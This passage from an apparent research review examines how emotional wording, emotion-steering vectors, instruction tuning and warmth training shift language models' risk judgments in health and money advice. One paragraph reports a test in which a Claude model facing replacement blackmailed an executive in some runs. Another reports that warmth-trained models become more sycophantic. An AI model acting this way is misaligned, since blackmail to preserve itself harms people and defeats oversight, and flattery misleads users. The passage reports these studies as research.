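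Lin and colleagues also tested random vectors, and the results change the meaning of the finding about reasoning. The table shows four of the models, all with reasoning, as percentages of the possible range:

| Model | Emotion vectors: total shift | Emotion vectors: shift in the human direction | Random vector: total shift | Random vector: shift in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.3 | 6.7 | 29.1 | 0.4 |
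| Phi-4-mini | 19.6 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.9 | 1.4 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.6 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.1 |

The random vector moved decisions slightly further than the emotion vectors did, and it did so in all 23 models when they reasoned. Only the small shift in the human direction appears to be specific to emotion. Reasoning also increased the effect of the random vector in 19 of the 23 models, so in these experiments reasoning made models more sensitive to disturbance in general. The vector acts on every token the model writes, so a longer chain of reasoning gives it more opportunities to change the outcome. In the Qwen3 models, decisions moved further as the reasoning became longer.

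There is also little evidence that the fear vector induced anything like fear. Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models at one layer at a time and asked them to name their current emotion. At a strength of 1, within the range used in the games, fear was not the most likely answer at any of 88 layers. Even at much higher strengths, it was the most likely answer at no more than seven. Steering several layers at once, as in the games, may have had more effect.

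*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that irrelevant, non-emotional cues in the context shifted the choices of every model tested, and that neither greater size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect. There is no written rule, like the lender's in the mortgage case, for how much weight a model should give to a steering vector or an assigned role.

### Whose emotion the model represents

When a user writes "I'm terrified", the model has to represent somebody else's fear. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, examined how a large model does this. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions and removed patterns that were also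 common in neutral text.

The resulting vectors responded to the meaning of a message as well as its tone. In one test, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. The "terrified" vector, an internal representation of fear, became more active at the higher dose, especially just before the reply, even though the user sounded equally happy in both versions.

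The model also kept the user's emotion separate from the emotion of its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the two should differ. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about, like the embarrassed man in the opening example. The emotions active at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those active just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The emotions active just before the reply predicted its emotional content well (a correlation of 0.87). In the chest-pain case, the model began its reply by telling the user directly that such pains needed proper attention.

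The model represented the current speaker's emotions with one set of vectors and the other speaker's with a different, almost unrelated set. The vectors from the stories resembled the current speaker's set. Adding a story-based fear vector while the model replies is therefore closer to making the reply fearful than to showing the model a frightened user. Other models may represent emotions differently, but this finding is a good reason not to treat steering as a substitute for emotional messages.

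Such vectors can change a large model's serious decisions. In one test, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a desperation vector substantially increased the rate, and adding a calm vector greatly reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these effects do not imply that the model feels anything.

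An emotion vector may also change how a model writes without changing what it decides, at least in a very small model. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) injected vectors recorded during earlier frightening episodes into a model with only 1 billion parameters. When the model then continued a story set on a quiet street after dark, the average threat rating rose from 3.5 to 4.9 out of 10. In a separate decision task, the vectors alone had no significant effect, but when the model also had a written summary of its earlier experiences, they raised the share of good choices from 52% to 80%.

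A user's emotion could still affect a risk judgment indirectly. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages about an anniversary party, one from a user whose marriage had been going well and one from a user whose marriage had been hard. The difference persisted in the model's later layers through the identical words that followed. A frightened opening sentence might similarly alter how a model represents the symptoms listed after it, but the researchers did not test whether this changes any estimate of danger.

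Researchers could record how active the fear vectors are when a model reads calm and frightened versions of the same medical message, then remove the difference by steering. If the model then gave the same advice for both versions as it had originally given for the calm one, the fear vectors would explain the change in advice. Miao and colleagues used a similar method, with partial success, to make a small model refuse fewer harmless requests from distressed users.

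## Base models and instruction-tuned models compared

The steering experiments show that an emotion vector can change a model's decisions, but they don't show when in training the model learned to connect emotion with risk. The connection may have formed in pretraining. Later training may then have strengthened it or, as Chun and Elkins propose, taught the model to keep emotion out of its decisions.

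According to InfoQ (2026), the Anthropic researchers who studied Claude's emotion vectors think that such representations emerge as a model learns from human text, and that later training reinforces human-like responses. That may explain why a model represents fear, but it doesn't show whether fear affects the model's estimates of danger. To find out which stage of training produces any such effect, researchers have to compare a base model with the instruction-tuned model made from it.

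### Getting an answer from a base model

To test a base model, an experimenter has to write a prompt in which the answer is the natural next word. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ended each prompt with the opening of a short data record, broken off where the decision belongs. They then read the probability that the model gave to each possible decision as the next word. For a choice between accepting and rejecting an offer, they calculated

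*p(accept) = P("accept") / [P("accept") + P("reject")]*.

The calculation involves no random sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same result. That result can mislead when the model gives most of the probability to words other than the listed decisions. If "accept" has a probability of 2% and "reject" 1%, the formula gives 67% for "accept", although other words have 97% of the probability. Shapira and colleagues therefore excluded any pair in which either model gave the listed decisions less than 80% of the probability on average. Base models failed this check badly when the prompt asked for the decision in ordinary language.

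The format of the prompt can also distort the comparison. Developers train chatbots, but not base models, on conversations with special markers between the turns. Giving each model its usual format makes the prompts differ, but a shared format may suit one model better than the other. Shapira and colleagues tested the models with each in its usual format, with both in plain text, and with both in the chat format. They relied on a result only because it held in all three tests.

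Instruction tuning also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which makes drift harder to compare. The same change in the odds shifts the probability of a near-certain answer much less than that of an undecided one. A tuned model can therefore drift less than its base model even if the wording affects both equally. Comparing changes in odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

Even a well-matched pair of base and instruction-tuned models usually differs by several stages of training. If their risk judgments differ, at least one of those stages had an effect, but the comparison can't identify which.

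### A base model as loan underwriter

Chun and Elkins gave their hardship stories to one base model, Qwen3 8B. They ran 480 trials on twelve cases. The model failed to follow the required answer format in 68.3% of trials, compared with 0.2% for two tuned models. In the 152 valid replies, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −2.1 percentage points (95% interval −17.6 to +13.9).

This interval is too wide to show whether the base model is stable. The model could be as steady as the tuned ones, or 17 in every 100 applicants could lose their approval because of a sad story. The valid replies may also be unrepresentative, since the model may have been more likely to answer some cases in the right format than others. Chun and Elkins report no positive control for this model, so it is unclear whether it applied the rules at all.

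The two tuned models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 8B Instruct, neither of which is a tuned version of Qwen3 8B, so even a precise result could not have separated the effect of tuning from differences in size, developer and training text. Chun and Elkins conclude that instruction-tuned models resist emotional stories and pretrained models do not. Their data support only the narrower claim that this base model could not reliably follow a protocol written for chatbots. Reading the probabilities of "approve" and "deny" directly, as Shapira and colleagues did with their decisions, might have recovered many of the lost answers.

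### How models rate gains and losses

Another base model gave usable answers to a simpler question. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a lottery with even odds, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In a separate task, the models chose between a gamble with even odds and a sure amount. The other nine models were instruction-tuned, and Marks and Vollberg ran each of them as 30 simulated participants, each with a different random selection and order of questions. They do not treat the ratings as evidence that a model feels anything.

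They described the ratings with the formula

*v(x) = βx^ρ*,

fitted separately to gains and losses. The scale *β* is the size of the rating for £1, and *ρ* sets how fast the rating grows with the amount. If *ρ* is 1, winning £10 rates ten times as high as winning £1.

Two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, gave their ratings under three conditions. They saw each outcome in a separate prompt, or one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, or all in a single prompt. These are approximate ratings for Kimi K2.5, calculated from the published values of *β* and *ρ*:

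| Condition | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 11 | 40 | −13 | −42 |
| All in one prompt | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |

When each outcome appeared in a separate prompt, a prize ten times as large raised the rating by only about 60%. The nine tuned models had values of *ρ* between 0.01 and 0.37 in this condition, far below the 0.88 estimated from people's choices. GPT-4o mini gave almost the same rating whatever the amount. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano saw all the outcomes together, *ρ* rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so their ratings grew nearly in proportion to the money.

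Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses when shown each outcome alone. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 or more the highest possible rating but rated equal losses at only about −26. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally. Marks and Vollberg call the models' pattern "silicon gain amplification", and it mostly weakened, disappeared or reversed when the models could compare outcomes. A second study, about rises and falls in share prices, gave similar results.

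The models' choices followed the average payoff much more closely than their ratings would suggest. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. The others were less consistent, and GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less. Marks and Vollberg also estimated the weight each model gave a loss relative to an equal gain. The ratios ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with around 2 for people. The preference for gains seen in the ratings was largely absent from the choices.

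To test whether the ratings influenced the choices, Marks and Vollberg tried to predict each simulated participant's choices from its own ratings. The ratings did not predict choices reliably better than the sums of money alone did. The clearest exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings, but even then a money-based formula fitted to each participant predicted choices at least as well.

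Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that models keep feelings and decisions separate. A choice always presents two outcomes together, and the ratings also lost most of their asymmetry when the models could compare outcomes, so a single set of values could underlie both ratings and choices. The same caution applies to risk judgments. If a model rates one danger in isolation and then chooses between two treatments, its answers may differ because only the choice involves a comparison.

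The base model was Llama 3.1 405B. Marks and Vollberg ended its prompts mid-sentence so that the next number would be the rating, and 4,626 of 4,800 trials gave a usable answer. The model showed the same two patterns as most of the tuned models, with a *ρ* of about 0.07 and stronger ratings for gains. It rated winning £5 at about +41 and losing £5 at about −32. Instruction tuning is therefore unlikely to be the only source of the preference for gains. Marks and Vollberg suggest that it may come from human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones.

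The researchers describe the base result as preliminary. The provider withdrew the base model before they had corrected their prompts, so they tested it with an older version that did not state the 50% chance and lacked spaces between some sentences. The model rated outcomes only in separate prompts, and 62% of its simulated participants showed the preference for gains. The study also had no tuned version of the 405B model. The closest relative was Llama 3.1 70B, the only tuned model with a mixed pattern. Tuning may have weakened the preference in this family, but the difference in size or prompts could also explain the contrast.

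The experiment also differs from the case of a frightened user, because it measured a model's reports of how a gain or loss would feel, using prompts with no emotional appeal. Its results therefore make a pretraining origin more plausible for gain and loss effects than for effects of fear or urgency.

### Swapping the instruction data

Earlier evidence seemed to point to instruction tuning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three biases, one of which concerns risk. People tend to prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. If both chances are a quarter as large, so that the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, they tend to prefer the $4,000. This is the certainty effect. The score is the share of choices for the $3,000 in the first kind of problem minus the share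 in the second:

| Model family | Base model | Tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 and 0.67 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The score rose in every family, and Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning creates or amplifies such biases. But they scored the tuned models on their written answers and the base models on which of the listed answers was more probable. A base model that ignored the odds and chose at random would also score zero, so some of the rise may mean only that the tuned models had understood the question.

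Two years later, three of the same researchers ran an experiment that separates the stages better. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each pairing, which produced twelve tuned models. They then scored every model on 32 biases, including the framing effect and loss aversion, and compared the resulting profiles.

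The models' bias profiles varied more with their base model than with their instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from instruction data. Profiles were on average 12% further apart for models with different bases than for models with the same base. The corresponding difference for instruction data was only 4%. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

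Pretraining thus had more influence than the choice of instruction data, but neither accounts for most of the variation between the models. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers everything that distinguishes the two base models. The comparison pools all 32 biases, so it does not show where the framing effect in particular comes from.

The 2025 results also offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The paper gives base scores for three biases, and OLMo and T5 showed almost none of these before tuning. The biases appeared after tuning, and their direction depended mainly on the base model. Pretraining may leave a tendency that becomes visible only when tuning enables the model to answer the question.

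However, the twelve models learned only from examples of instructions and answers, not from comparisons between answers. People making those comparisons might reward a chatbot for agreeing with an upset user, and the experiment could not have detected a bias that arises at that stage.

### More caution, or more sensitivity

Further training can change how cautious a model is. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained the base version of Mistral 7B on data meant to make it harmless, helpful and honest. The base model gave mostly neutral answers when asked about its attitude to risk. After training on all three qualities, 98% of the answers were risk-averse. The trained model also put less money into a risky asset and favoured government bonds over shares. Instructions to seek risk did not easily reverse this.

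In one test, the model could invest part of $10 in an asset that was equally likely to double the money or lose it. The average profit is zero, so refusing to invest costs nothing on average. Training had a more worrying effect on forecasts of companies' future investment, which Ouyang and colleagues had the models make from transcripts of earnings calls. The average score fell from 0.124 for the base model to 0.001 for the model trained on all three qualities, whose forecasts were no longer informative.

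These results concern a model's general level of caution, and emotional wording could have a large or small effect at any level. But strong caution can hide an effect of fear, as in the triage tests, so comparing base and tuned models requires cases where both are undecided.

Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted human decisions, and their results suggest why tuning might have different effects in different settings. In multi-round games such as bargaining, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. On single choices between lotteries, the tuned model predicted better in about two-thirds of 90 pairs. Telling the models to take on an emotional persona hardly affected the base models' lead in bargaining and negotiation, where they predicted better in 102 of 106 comparisons.

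Their explanation is that tuning teaches a model what people approve of, which can differ from what people do. Players in a long game retaliate and bear grudges, and a model trained to give approved answers underestimates this. The experiment tests a model's predictions about other people, not its own judgments about risk. Still, the explanation would fit two findings that seem to conflict. People approve of a loan officer who applies the rules regardless of a sad story, and of a friend who is gentle with someone sad. A tuned model might have learned both norms and follow whichever one fits the prompt.

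### Warmth training and sad users

Some kinds of later training make models more sensitive to a user's emotion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with five instruction-tuned models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained each model on the rewritten replies. They compared each retrained model with its original on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

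The warm models made more errors on all four kinds of question. For medicine, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. The article's abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for questions without any added text was 7.4. Ibrahim and colleagues also added first-person statements to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

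| Statement added to the question | Extra errors of warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference only | 5.2 |

Warmth training raised the error rate by 11.9 points when the user was sad and by 7.4 points when the question stood alone. Pretraining cannot explain this 4.5-point difference, because each warm model began as the original it was compared with. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test fear. The figures describe only the gap between the warm and original models, so they do not show how much sadness affected the originals.

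A control experiment makes it unlikely that extra training of any kind would have had the same effect. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Simply instructing a model to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

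The rewriting instructions suggest how warmth could affect accuracy. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to offer sincere reassurance and validate the user's feelings while preserving every fact. These demands can conflict when the subject is a danger, because telling a worried person that things will be fine is itself a risk judgment. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so they may have missed some in which reassurance had softened a warning.

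Warmth training also increased sycophancy. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when users expressed both a false belief and an emotion, and 6.8 when they expressed neither. The false belief therefore seems to have mattered much more than the emotion. In a medical example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models say it is a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

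The embarrassed man with chest pain presents both risks, since he expresses a feeling and suggests that the pain is nothing. But the experiment measured errors on questions with known answers, so it does not show whether a warm model would be slower to recommend an ambulance. Companies may also train their chatbots in ways that better protect accuracy.

### A matched experiment

Two simple explanations no longer fit the evidence. Training on human preferences cannot be the only source of human-like biases, because a base model already rated gains more strongly than losses and because the choice of base model influences which biases appear after tuning. Pretraining cannot be the only source of sensitivity to emotion, because warmth training increased the effect of sadness. Neither finding settles what ordinary instruction tuning does to a model's response to fear or urgency. Four explanations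 remain, and they predict different changes from the base model to the tuned one:

| Explanation | Effect of emotional wording | Effect of a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity comes from pretraining, and tuning leaves it alone | Stays the same | Stays the same or grows |
| Tuning brings out a tendency that was already there | Grows | Grows about as much |
| Tuning rewards answers that suit the user's mood | Grows | Changes little |
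| Tuning teaches the model to set emotion aside | Shrinks | Stays the same or grows |

The last column is needed because a base model may respond weakly to everything in a prompt. If tuning doubles the effect of both tone and facts, the model has probably become better at using the prompt in general.

To test these predictions, researchers could use a model such as OLMo, whose weights and training data are public, and save a copy after each stage of training. They would write several hundred borderline medical and financial cases, each in a calm version, a distressed version and a calm version with one important fact changed. Every copy would receive the same plain-text prompt, ending where the recommendation belongs, and the tuned copies would also receive it in their chat format. If *p* is the probability of the cautious recommendation, its log odds are

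*L = ln[p / (1 − p)]*,

and the effects of tone and of the changed fact are

*T = L(distressed) − L(calm)* and *F = L(changed fact) − L(calm)*.

Here is an invented result:

| | Calm | Distressed | Changed fact | *T* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Tuned model | 80% | 90% | 95% | 0.81 | 1.56 |

In log odds, the effect of tone is twice as large in the tuned model as in the base model, and the effect of the fact is nearly twice as large. This would support the second explanation. Ordinary drift would not show the change, because distress raises the recommendation rate by 10 points in both models.

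The saved copies would show when the sensitivity changes, but not which part of the training data changes it. To find that out, the researchers could train separate copies of one base model on warm, cold and unedited replies to distressed users, then repeat the training with a second base model. Each combination would need several random seeds. In the experiment with swapped instruction data, some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another, so a chance result from a single run could easily be mistaken for an effect of warmth.

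## What unstable judgments mean for advice on health, money and safety

An unstable risk estimate usually harms people only when it changes what they do. This is more likely when the estimate is close to the point where the advice changes, and that point depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### When a changed estimate changes the advice

Suppose that missing an emergency costs 50 times as much as a needless visit to a doctor. If the chance of an emergency is *p*, staying at home has an expected cost of 50*p*, counted in needless visits, and going has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The patient should go if

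*50p > 1 − p*, which means *p* > 1/51 ≈ 2%.

Suppose the facts in a message justify an estimate of 1.5%, and frightened wording that adds no evidence doubles the odds in the model's judgment. The estimate rises to about 3%, and the advice changes from staying at home to seeing a doctor. If the facts had justified 40%, doubling the odds would have raised the estimate to 57%. That is a much larger rise in percentage points, but the advice would have been to see a doctor either way.

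Under the same assumptions, the harm from a wrong answer depends on how far the true risk is from the threshold. At a true risk of 1.5%, going has an expected loss of 0.985 and staying has an expected loss of 0.75, so going leaves the frightened patient worse off by about a quarter of a visit on average. If the true risk is 3% and an embarrassed tone halves the estimate, the patient who stays at home is worse off by about half a visit. Both differences are small because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. A patient with a true risk of 10% who wrongly stays at home is worse off by about four visits. A flip rate counts these three errors equally, so it is a poor measure of harm unless researchers also report how serious the affected cases were.

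The threshold varies between patients for reasons unrelated to tone. If someone lives hours from a hospital and a visit is five times as burdensome, the threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9%. A model's advice should change when the prompt includes this information.

Decisions about money have thresholds too. In the startup question, the user gives the chance of success, so wording can affect the advice without changing that estimate. If the user would lose $8,000 on failure and gain $6,000 on success, the investment breaks even at a 57% chance of success. At the stated 60%, the user would gain $400 on average, but a model that weighs losses 13% more heavily than gains would advise against investing, so wording that slightly emphasizes failure could be enough to reverse the advice.

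Other questions should have the same answer whatever the wording. If a caller who claims to be from the user's bank wants them to move their savings, it is worth phoning the bank on its published number even if fraud is very unlikely, because the call takes a few minutes and the user could lose everything they have. A person whose carbon monoxide alarm is sounding should leave the house, even if they feel fine and think the alarm is faulty.

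### The same threshold for a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people write to a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency. The model separates emergencies from other cases equally well whatever the wording (*d′* = 2), but the wording moves its criterion. The table shows what would happen if all 1,000 wrote in the same way, with the costs as before:

| How they write | Criterion *c* | Emergencies missed, of 20 | Needless visits, of 980 | Total cost, in visits |
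|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly | 0 | 3 | 155 | 305 |
| Fearfully | −0.5 | 1 | 302 | 352 |
| Playing it down | +0.5 | 6 | 65 | 365 |

If one missed emergency counts as much as 50 needless visits, both kinds of emotional wording make the advice worse. Fearful wording prevents two missed emergencies but causes 147 needless visits, or about 74 for each emergency caught. Playing symptoms down avoids 90 visits but adds three missed emergencies, so it avoids only 30 visits for each emergency missed.

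The calm criterion is close to the best one in this example only because of the numbers chosen. Many of the older models in the triage studies told nearly everyone to see a doctor. Fearful wording would make such a model's advice worse, and playing down symptoms could improve it on average.

Real models can also become worse at telling the cases apart. Gourabathina and colleagues compared how often each model missed necessary care with how often it recommended unnecessary care. When judging whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unnecessary care than several other models but missed much more necessary care after some rewrites. DeepSeek-R1-32B often had high rates of both errors when judging whether a patient needed a visit or a test. Changing its threshold for recommending care would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

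### How often real messages carry emotion

Hogan, Luger and colleagues (2018), in *Patient Centeredness in Electronic Communication*, classified 373 messages that patients sent to staff at eight US veterans' health facilities in 2013. They found concern or worry in 39.9% of the messages, a negative attitude in 14.2%, anger or irritation in 7.0% and sadness in 2.4%. A message could have several labels, and 70.2% were labelled neutral in attitude. Only 111 messages were not neutral, so at least 38 of the 149 worried messages were neutral in attitude. Patients' worry is therefore often less obvious than in the experiments' sentences about freaking out.

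These figures are only a rough guide to what people write to chatbots. Most of the patients were men, with an average age of about 60, and 83% of the messages dealt at least partly with practical matters such as appointments and refills. The sample included only conversations that staff chose to save in the medical record. The researchers had no label for playing symptoms down, so the study doesn't show how common that is.

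People ask chatbots for advice on subjects where emotional wording could matter. In a 2026 study of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, Anthropic found that 27% concerned health and wellness and 11% personal finance.

### Who bears the error

People who understate their symptoms risk the more serious error, because they may go without treatment. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three newer models still gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% to 22% of high-risk breathing cases. If a patient's embarrassment affects a model the way the relatives' reassurance affected ChatGPT Health, it would add to the risk of undertreatment in borderline cases.

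People who write expressively are more likely to pay for visits and tests they don't need, at least when the model treats fear as a sign of danger. How much they spend depends on whether they follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which a tool recommended overly urgent care to 10 of 126 users. Of those 10, 60% intended to follow the advice. That is presumably six people, too few for a reliable estimate.

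A model could also treat expressive writing as a sign of anxiety and miss a real illness, as some of the internists who watched the histrionic actress might have done. These errors may affect some groups more than others. Parents with a foreign accent often reported high worry to the Danish helpline, so a system that reacts to worry could treat them differently from other parents whose children are equally ill.

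A third group rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. Suppose a model wrongly says "wait" in 10% of its replies to a case that needs a doctor. Someone who asks up to five times in separate conversations has a 41% chance of being told to wait, if the replies are independent. If more reassuring descriptions raise the error rate to 20%, that chance rises to 67%. An anxious person who distrusts reassurance could get a needless warning in the same way.

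Sycophancy would make it easier for users to get the answer they want. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's study, that Claude often validates users' views on legal, health and financial questions, but Anthropic says that Claude mostly avoids sycophancy when giving guidance. People who ask again may also add new details, which are often what an adviser needs, so a model should not ignore them. It could tell the user which new fact changed its advice. If it can't name one, the user has a reason to distrust the new answer.

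### Comfort and the estimate of danger

A good adviser responds to distress, partly because worry can be evidence of serious illness, as the Danish figures show. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that they used language models for emotional support as well as for medical decisions. Research links human clinicians' empathy to less distress and greater satisfaction with care among patients. A terrified patient may also be less likely to follow a cold list of instructions.

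None of this requires the model to change its estimate because the user is upset. As with the man with chest pain, the manner of the reply can vary while the recommendation stays the same. The model can reasonably take more care in delivering a serious warning, but the manner it chooses should not change its estimate of the danger.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model named alarming diagnoses without addressing how the user might feel about them. In the same conversation, it changed its assessment of the symptoms from "likely to be short-lived" to "a cause for concern" without explaining the change. Models in the study sometimes said they were sorry to hear about the first complaint but offered no sympathy later, when the news was worse.

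A system could choose the tone of its reply separately from the medical recommendation. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, developed a scheme for judging, before anyone writes a reply, whether a health question calls for an emotional response. Two trained annotators without medical backgrounds applied it to 1,296 real questions. They disagreed on 24% about whether the reply should express warmth or concern, and on 31% about whether it should acknowledge the patient's feelings or circumstances. Distress that patients only implied was especially hard to classify. Models will therefore sometimes choose the wrong tone, which is a good reason to keep that choice from influencing the medical recommendation.

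The separation does not work when the emotion is the problem. If someone writes that they feel hopeless and want to die, those words are the main evidence of danger. Anthropic says Claude should respond to such messages with compassion and direct the person to human support, such as a helpline or a trusted friend.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health did not reliably show a crisis support banner to patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, even though such results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. In a wider test of this kind, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 cases, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not identified a method than for patients who had.

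### Extracting and rewriting the facts

Stating the chances of both success and failure works well when a user gives a clear figure for either, but most messages about symptoms contain no such number. The closest equivalent is to have a model first list the facts, including each symptom, when it began, how severe it is and who reported it. A second call to the model then judges the case from the list alone.

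None of the experiments described so far tested exactly this procedure on emotional messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest that giving a model more structured facts can be both helpful and dangerous. Adding measurements and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing needless visits. In the two emergency scenarios, however, under-triage was 56.2% with these findings and 46.9% without them. The difference was not significant, but the results give no sign that the added facts helped the model recognise those emergencies.

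Unlike laboratory results, extraction also adds no new information. The model that makes the list could react to tone, for example by recording "severe pain" for a frightened patient and "some discomfort" for a calm one. Quoting the patient's own words for severity would limit this. The list should also record how worried the patient or parent is and why, since a parent's remark that "she has never been like this before" partly describes the illness.

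Neutral rewriting removes the emotion from a message but keeps its form. The evidence for it is discouraging. In *Green Shielding*, neutral descriptions led models to list fewer of the dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out. In the benchmark experiment by Zhao and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered accuracy whatever the emotion. Rewriting can also delete relevant facts. If a user copies a text message that threatens to close their account within the hour, the urgency is a sign of fraud, and rewriting the message as "the bank requests a transfer" would remove the best clue.

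A developer could also steer a model towards fear to catch more dangers, as Zhou did with unsafe buildings. But every user would then get judgments closer to those in the fearful row of the table, including users who already receive too many warnings.

### Written rules

Explicit decision rules are the best-supported way to keep emotional stories from swaying a model's judgment. The models that Chun and Elkins tested detected the stories, but the stories did not change their decisions. When asked to list inadmissible content, the models used emotional terms such as "hardship" or "distress" in 53.9% of replies to emotional prompts and 4.8% of replies to neutral ones.

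The rules worked best when they referred to measurable facts. In four of the financial and medical cases, the models changed their decision correctly in 97% to 100% of trials when a decisive fact changed. In two academic cases that depended on judging documents, they did so in only 44% and 55% of trials. A bank has an applicant's credit score, but a person at home with chest pain may be unable to measure their blood oxygen, so rules for chatbots would have to rely on facts that patients can report, such as where the pain is, how long it has lasted and whether it spreads to the arm.

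A strict rule also discards anything the people who wrote it didn't anticipate, which could include distress that is real evidence of illness. A triage rule could allow for this by treating strong worry as one reason for a closer look, but not as enough to decide the case.

### Asking a question

If a message leaves the danger unclear, the simplest remedy is to ask for the missing fact. A question is worth asking first if the answer could plausibly move the estimated risk across the threshold. At an estimate of 1.5%, an answer that raises the odds of an emergency by a third is enough to change the advice. At 40%, an answer would have to cut the odds by a factor of about 33 to change the advice, so the model should recommend care immediately and ask any questions afterwards.

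According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI says a good health response includes recognising when more context is needed. But a model that asks for more context may not use the answer well. Most of the models Samanta and colleagues tested judged urgency less accurately in conversation than when given the symptoms in plain form.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept a recommendation, even a flawed one. A frightened patient who feels heard could be more easily convinced by wrong advice to wait. A chatbot should therefore state which of the user's answers affected its advice and what it still does not know.

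### Comparing reworded prompts

A system could also write calm, frightened and dismissive versions of each message, run all three and compare the advice. DeFrame does something similar with two versions, but its tests covered stereotypes, not risk. The rewrites would have to preserve the facts, and each version adds cost and delay.

It is harder to decide what the system should do when the versions disagree. If it always chose the most cautious answer, the results for the thousand-message example would match the fearful row of the table, with 302 needless visits. Choosing the middle answer would produce the results in the calm row, whatever each user's own style. The second policy looks better here, but only because the model's response to calm messages was about right. Neither policy would correct the error if the model overlooked a severe asthma attack in all three versions.

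The comparison may be more useful as a warning that a case is close to the threshold. The system could then ask a question or pass the case to a person. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, gain and loss wording produced different recommendations in about a third of comparisons, so this check could send many cases for review.

### Human review

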